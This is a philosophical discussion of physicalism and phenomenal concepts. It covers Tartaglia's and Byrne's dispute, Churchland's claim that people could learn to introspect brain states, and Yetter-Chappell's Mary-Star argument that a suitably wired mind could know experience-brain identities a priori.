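In *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, Tartaglia (2013) defends a version of Pereboom's hypothesis but traces the error to people's concepts. He thinks people inherited phenomenal concepts from dualism, and that these concepts represent experiences as having properties that nothing physical could have. A child who thinks of whales as big fish is still thinking about whales, and when she learns that they are mammals, she revises her concept without giving it up. Tartaglia wants physicalists to revise their concepts of experiences in the same way, by removing the phenomenal part. Pereboom, by contrast, is willing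 to keep phenomenal properties and identify them with physical ones.

Tartaglia's main argument is directed at physicalists who accept that pain and its appearance are the same thing:

1. Pain is the firing of C-fibres.
2. Pain is the introspective appearance of pain.
3. So the firing of C-fibres is the introspective appearance of the firing of C-fibres.

He thinks that a physicalist cannot accept the conclusion. A scientist could explain what the firing of C-fibres is without mentioning introspection, and physicalists believe that science is the final authority on this. So if pain is physical, people who think of it as essentially an appearance misrepresent it.

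Byrne replies that phenomenal concepts do not represent experiences as either physical or non-physical. If such a concept only refers to a property, it is hard to see how it could misrepresent that property. It is even harder to see how it could represent the property as non-physical, since philosophers took centuries to develop that theoretical notion.

Byrne also denies that a scientific explanation has to mention everything essential to a thing. Some philosophers believe that an animal's parents are essential to it, but a zoologist can explain what the animal is without identifying them. Likewise, being an introspective appearance might be essential to a brain state even though no neuroscientist would mention it. Byrne accepts that a *complete* account of the brain state would have to mention it, but assigns that part to metaphysics. His view is consistent with physicalism if physicalism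 means that everything is physical, but not if it means that physics can explain everything. Goff would probably say Byrne has conceded that science does not reveal the whole nature of a brain state.

Tartaglia also argues that some kind of error usually explains why people have two unconnected concepts of one thing. His example is a person who thinks there are two men called Paderewski when there is only one. Byrne answers that someone who does not know her pain is a brain state is ignorant, not in error. If she goes on to believe that the two are distinct, her belief is false, but neither concept need be at fault. It would be odd to say that one of the two concepts of Paderewski misrepresents him, because there would be no reason to pick that one over the other.

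Tartaglia could insist that even the thought "*that* pain" involves more than pointing. He thinks a person must conceive of the pain as a subjective appearance, since otherwise she might be referring to the part of her body that hurts. But a small child can presumably attend to a pain without distinguishing subjective appearances from objective reality. Byrne's account seems more plausible for such simple thoughts, while Tartaglia may be right about adults' more theoretical ideas about their experiences.

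If Byrne is right, introspection provides no evidence for or against physicalism, and the intuition of revelation must have another source. Tartaglia traces the appeal of phenomenal concepts partly to four centuries of dualist philosophy and partly to a mistake that U. T. Place called the phenomenological fallacy. Someone who closes his eyes may seem to see a red patch. He is in a state like the one he is in when he sees red things, but nothing in front of him is red, and neither is his state. He still looks for something that is red, and settles on a property of his experience. According to Tartaglia, phenomenal properties are fictions that come from this kind of reasoning.

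On Tartaglia's view, the man knows that he is in the sort of state he is usually in when he sees something red. The woman can likewise know that she is in pain, but she recognises it by its functional properties, not by a phenomenal property. This departs considerably from what people ordinarily believe about themselves. It also brings back Liu's difficulty of finding a role that only pains have and that a person could learn from her pain alone. On Byrne's view, the woman knows her pain by how it feels. She has to give up only the idea that how it feels tells her whether it is physical.

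*What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* rejects compromises of this sort, arguing that if physicalism is true, consciousness must be a kind of illusion, and that there is "no stable middle ground". But such compromises look unstable mainly to people who think that knowing how pain feels must include knowing what pain is, which Byrne, Balog and McLaughlin deny.

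## Whether people could learn to introspect brain states

Balog, Byrne and McLaughlin describe people who think of their pains simply as pains. Perhaps somebody who knew enough neuroscience could attend to her headache and notice that her C-fibres were firing, as directly as other people notice that their heads hurt. Churchland (1985) argues in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* that people could learn to do this.

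"Directly" means without inference. In *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, Mandik gives the example of V5, an area of the cortex involved in seeing motion. Someone who watches a car go by and infers from what she has read that her V5 must be active is not introspecting her brain. But if the thought about V5 came to her as automatically as the thought that something was moving, she would be introspecting a brain state as a brain state. Knowing that experiences are brain states is not enough, just as someone can know that a speck on the horizon is a horse without being able to see it as one.

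### Perceiving with the help of a theory

Churchland begins with the traditional account of how one scientific theory *reduces* an older one. On this account, the new theory must imply the older one when combined with rules that connect their vocabularies, such as that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Churchland objects that most of the older theories are, strictly speaking, false. Real gases do not quite obey the classical gas law, and caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, does not exist. He therefore requires only that the new theory imply a close counterpart of the old one, stated in the new theory's own terms. If the match is close enough, we can reasonably conclude that both theories describe the same properties.

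On this account, nobody has to deduce statements about warmth from statements about molecules. The word "warm" does not occur in molecular theory, and physicists do not have to predict which concepts a culture will use. Churchland thinks the same is true of neuroscience and experience. Whether or not he is right, his claim about introspection depends only on the premise that experiences are brain states.

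Once people accept an identity of this kind, they can use the new theory to describe what they perceive. Someone who can feel that the air is at about 21°C could learn to feel that the mean kinetic energy of its molecules is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, since her skin has always responded to that property. Training can also make people notice more. A conductor hears distinct chords in a symphony that he heard as a single voice as a child. A wine taster who knows some chemistry can pick out the tannin, the glycol and a dozen other ingredients, and estimate the amount of each. An astronomer looking up without a telescope sees nearby planets and giant stars far behind them, where she used to see specks on a black dome.

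Churchland argues that introspection already depends on training of this kind, because people learn to distinguish the mental states that their language has words for. With a completed neuroscience, he thinks, they could learn a better set of distinctions and notice dopamine levels or the spiking frequencies of particular neural pathways. He writes that the improvement "could approximate a revelation", in the ordinary sense of the word.

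Thomas Nagel sent Churchland an argument that this is impossible:

1. I can know my mental states by introspection.
2. I cannot know my brain states by introspection.
3. So my mental states are not brain states.

Churchland answers that the second premise begs the question. If mental states are brain states, people have been introspecting brain states all along without realising it. One could argue in the same way that temperature is not molecular energy, because people can feel temperature but not molecular energy. Churchland says that introspecting one's brain would feel exactly the same as introspecting one's mind.

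Michael Tye and Fred Dretske would object for a different reason. They think a person who tries to introspect her experience of a blue square finds only the blueness and squareness of the thing she sees, and nothing about the experience itself. Mandik compares this to saying that one could mark a thermometer in degrees but not in millimetres. The height of the mercury carries information about the temperature of the room, but also about the mercury. Similarly, a sensation carries information about itself, and Mandik sees no reason why people could not learn to use it. This reply relies on a comparison between introspection and perception, which *Introspecting brain* questions. The comparison seems weaker than Mandik suggests, because the marks on a thermometer show only that someone *else* can read its state in two ways.

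### Detecting, classifying and discovering

Lewis wrote that discoveries in neurophysiology are not so easy, and Churchland expects people to introspect their dopamine levels. Whether they disagree depends on which of these abilities is in question:

- *Detecting* a neural state means responding to its presence, whether or not one knows that it is neural. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the woman with the headache can already do this, and so can a fox.
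- *Classifying* a neural state means applying a neural concept to it without inference.
- *Discovering* what the state is, in the sense that matters for revelation, means learning its essence from the experience alone.

Churchland says that people could learn to classify their brain states, and Lewis denies that they discover what these states are. These claims are compatible, because Churchland's trainees learn from neuroscientists what C-fibres are and that pain is C-fibre firing. They then learn to recognise by introspection something that other people discovered in a laboratory.

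An experiment in Churchland (2011), *Consciousness and the introspection of 'qualitative simples'*, illustrates this. If you stare at a word in the middle of a printed page for ten seconds and then look at the blank margin, you will see faint light and dark stripes. The neurons that responded to the bright gaps between the lines have become fatigued, so they represent parts of the margin as darker than they are. Churchland says that you are noticing the fatigue of your own neurons, but that you would probably never have known this without his explanation. He also says, as Lewis could have, that people's ability to tell their experiences apart does not reveal whatever complexity underlies them, and that finding out what they are telling apart is "a job for the sciences of the brain".

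A trained person might still find out by introspection that her C-fibres had just started firing, before any scientist knew it. But she could do so without finding out what her experience is, just as people who read a thermometer find out how warm a room is without finding out what warmth is. Lewis has no reason to deny that introspection could be useful in this way.

Suppose, however, that the woman's teachers had wrongly taught her that pain is the firing of D-fibres. With enough practice, she would "notice" D-fibres whenever her head hurt, and nothing about the headache would correct her. Mandik accepts that introspection can go wrong like this, as an instrument does when someone has marked its dial incorrectly. So even if her teachers were right, their evidence rather than her pain ruled out D-fibres.

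### Mary and the unfamiliar chord

Churchland can reply with an example to the objection that a trained person has merely learned to associate a feeling with a technical term. He imagines that Mary, while still in her black-and-white room, has learned to introspect her experiences of black, grey and white as spiking frequencies in her visual cortex. Someone then gives her a stimulus that produces her first experience of red, which for the sake of the example is a frequency of 90 hertz in the "gamma network". Churchland thinks that she might correctly identify it, by introspection alone, as the 90-hertz state that tomatoes cause. She could not have learned to associate the term with the feeling, because she had never had the feeling.

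Similarly, if you name an unusual chord that a very skilled musician has never heard and give him time to think about it, he can pick it out when you play him three or four chords. Chords sound undivided until people learn to hear the notes in them, so experiences of colour could also have parts that people haven't learned to notice. Churchland cites Edwin Land's theory of colour vision, in which three values specify each colour that people can see, and suggests that an experience of colour may literally be a three-element chord in the brain.

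Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, replied to three of Churchland's objections and insisted that Mary will not say "ho, hum" when she first sees red. Perhaps she would say it if she had already imagined red correctly. It is hard to be confident either way, because nobody has ever known as much about the brain as Mary does.

Even if Mary passed the test, she might have recognised only the structure of her experience. A musician can hear which notes are in a chord without hearing that they are vibrations of the air. Mary might likewise notice three elements in certain proportions without any sign that they were neural. She would do equally well if her experience were a non-physical state that had the same structure and always accompanied the same neural activity. So passing would show that she had more than a learned association, but not that she had insight into the essence of the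 experience.

Churchland's best reply is probably that nobody should expect such insight. People who feel the warmth of a room are perceiving molecular energy, even though the feeling does not teach them what molecules are. He believes people discover the essences of things by developing and testing theories, and he sees no reason to make an exception for experiences. The view is consistent, but it means he rejects revelation as firmly as Lewis did.

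### An agent who can match experiences to brain states

A mind might also connect experiences with brain states without training. In *An Argument Against Materialism*, McGinn thinks that people's ignorance of their brains isn't logically necessary, and that there could be people who knew their brain states as brain states through an inner sense. Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, tries to design a mind with this kind of ability.

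Yetter-Chappell argues against a posteriori physicalism, which she also calls type-B physicalism. She cites a 2009 survey in which 138 philosophers of mind said either that zombies are inconceivable or that they are conceivable but impossible. Of these, 66% chose the second answer, which is the a posteriori physicalist's view. She assumes for the sake of argument that physicalism is true and describes an agent whom we can call Mary-Star. Mary-Star knows all the general physical truths, has phenomenal concepts, and can tell immediately which physical state each of her experiences is. If Mary-Star knows these identities a priori, then phenomenal concepts are not isolated from physical ones in the way that a posteriori physicalists need.

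Yetter-Chappell starts from Balog and Papineau's theory that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to. She first imagines a computer with two kinds of file. A *descriptive* file stores a description of one of the computer's internal states, while a *constituted* file contains the state itself. The computer has to work out which description fits which state.

A programmer could give a computer a list of which files match, but the matches would then be arbitrary, like the connection between a triangle and the word "triangle". The programmer could instead describe a triangle with a grid of 0s and 1s in which the 1s form the same shape. A program can compare this description with the triangle itself, and if either changes, they will no longer match unless the other changes too. Yetter-Chappell supposes that the computer's files correspond in this way, and then that a conscious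 being has the same design. When Mary-Star first sees red, her brain compares the experience with the descriptions stored in her memory, and she immediately judges that *this* experience is a certain physical state.

Mary-Star would do better than Churchland's trainees if her textbooks described a state with the wrong structure, because she would find no match. But Yetter-Chappell acknowledges in a note that the mechanism responds to how a state is organised, not to what it is made of. If surgeons replaced Mary-Star's C-fibres with D-fibres that worked the same way, the mechanism would operate as before, so she does not rule out D-fibres by feeling pain either. To conclude that her pain is the firing of C-fibres, she has to combine the match with her knowledge of which nerve fibres play that role in creatures like her.

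### Why this might be a priori knowledge

Mary-Star is not aware of how her brain makes the match. Yetter-Chappell does not think this prevents her from having knowledge, because people know that *modus ponens* (the rule that lets one infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*") is valid without being aware of how they know it. Yetter-Chappell contrasts Mary-Star with a clairvoyant who finds true mathematical statements popping into his head. He is reliable, but his beliefs are not suitably connected to what makes them true. A good mathematician's intuitions are reliable because something in her mind mirrors the structure of the numbers. Mary-Star's position is even better, because the mechanism that produces her judgement contains the state she is judging.

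Yetter-Chappell argues that Mary-Star's knowledge is a priori even though she has to see red before she can have it, because the experience enables her to form the concept but does not justify her judgement. Her judgement relies only on the fact that a certain experience is a certain physical state, which is necessary if physicalism is true, whereas Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" relied on the contingent fact that he was thinking.

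A posteriori physicalists could say that Mary-Star's phenomenal concepts differ from ours. But her concept of red contains the experience and refers to it by how it feels, which is all that Balog's theory requires of a phenomenal concept. If human concepts are isolated and hers are not, the isolation comes from the way human minds happen to work. Yetter-Chappell admits that even a perfectly rational *human* might be able to conceive of zombies, but she thinks this would be a fact about human psychology, with no bearing on what is possible.

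She extends the argument to other theories of phenomenal concepts. If having such a concept means being able to recognise an experience, as Loar thought, then the brain must store information that guides recognition, and a differently wired brain could compare this information with a physical description.

Yetter-Chappell concludes that physicalists should be a priori physicalists, but of an unusual kind. She agrees with a posteriori physicalists that humans will never deduce how an experience feels, however much neuroscience they learn. In one version of Mary's story, her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. Yetter-Chappell thinks it would be crazy to deny that the trick would work, whereas Churchland thinks a well-trained Mary might notice it. Mary-Star certainly would notice it, and she would find it as odd to ask why her experience is a particular physical state as we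 find it to ask why a thing is identical to itself.

### Matching without understanding

Even with an excellent matching mechanism, Mary-Star may have no insight into what her experiences are. The answer simply occurs to her, and she might attend to her experience of red for hours without finding anything in it that explains why the description fits. Yetter-Chappell concedes that she has not shown that Mary-Star could consciously tell her position from that of a clairvoyant who receives the same truths from nowhere.

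Yetter-Chappell can answer that, if physicalism is true, Mary-Star is not missing anything, because the experience has no nature beyond its physical one. She judges as she does because of what the experience essentially is. Requiring her to be aware of the process behind her judgment as well would mean giving up much ordinary a priori knowledge.

This is a good answer to the charge that she has only an association, but it may not be enough to make her knowledge a priori. Suppose a woman has a chemical analyser in her tongue. The first time she drinks water, the analyser compares the molecules with descriptions in her memory, and she immediately judges that *this* stuff is H2O. The mechanism operates on the water itself, and her judgment is necessarily true, yet she seems to have learned it from experience. Yetter-Chappell would presumably reply that the water is not part of the woman's concept,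 while the experience of red is part of Mary-Star's. But as Levine pointed out, something can be physically present in a thought without being present to the thinker's mind. An a posteriori physicalist can therefore say that Mary-Star also has an analyser, which examines her own concepts.

Yetter-Chappell considers the objection that Mary-Star is inspecting her concepts and not just using them. She finds it hard to say how these differ, but suggests that a person who inspects a concept relies on the contingent fact that she has it. The example of the woman with the analyser suggests a different test, which is whether the mechanism uses features of a thing that play no part in how the person thinks of it. By that test, Mary-Star's knowledge is a posteriori, because she thinks of the experience of red by how it feels, while her brain makes the match by the experience's physical structure. Yetter-Chappell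 could object that the test assumes that the feeling and the physical structure are different features, which a physicalist denies. The a posteriori physicalist would then have to say that they are one feature, which Mary-Star thinks of in two ways.

Even if Yetter-Chappell is right that the knowledge is a priori, Mary-Star does not get it from her experience alone. Someone with the same wiring who had never studied the brain would have no descriptions of brain states to compare with her experience, so seeing red would teach her no more neurophysiology than it teaches anyone else.
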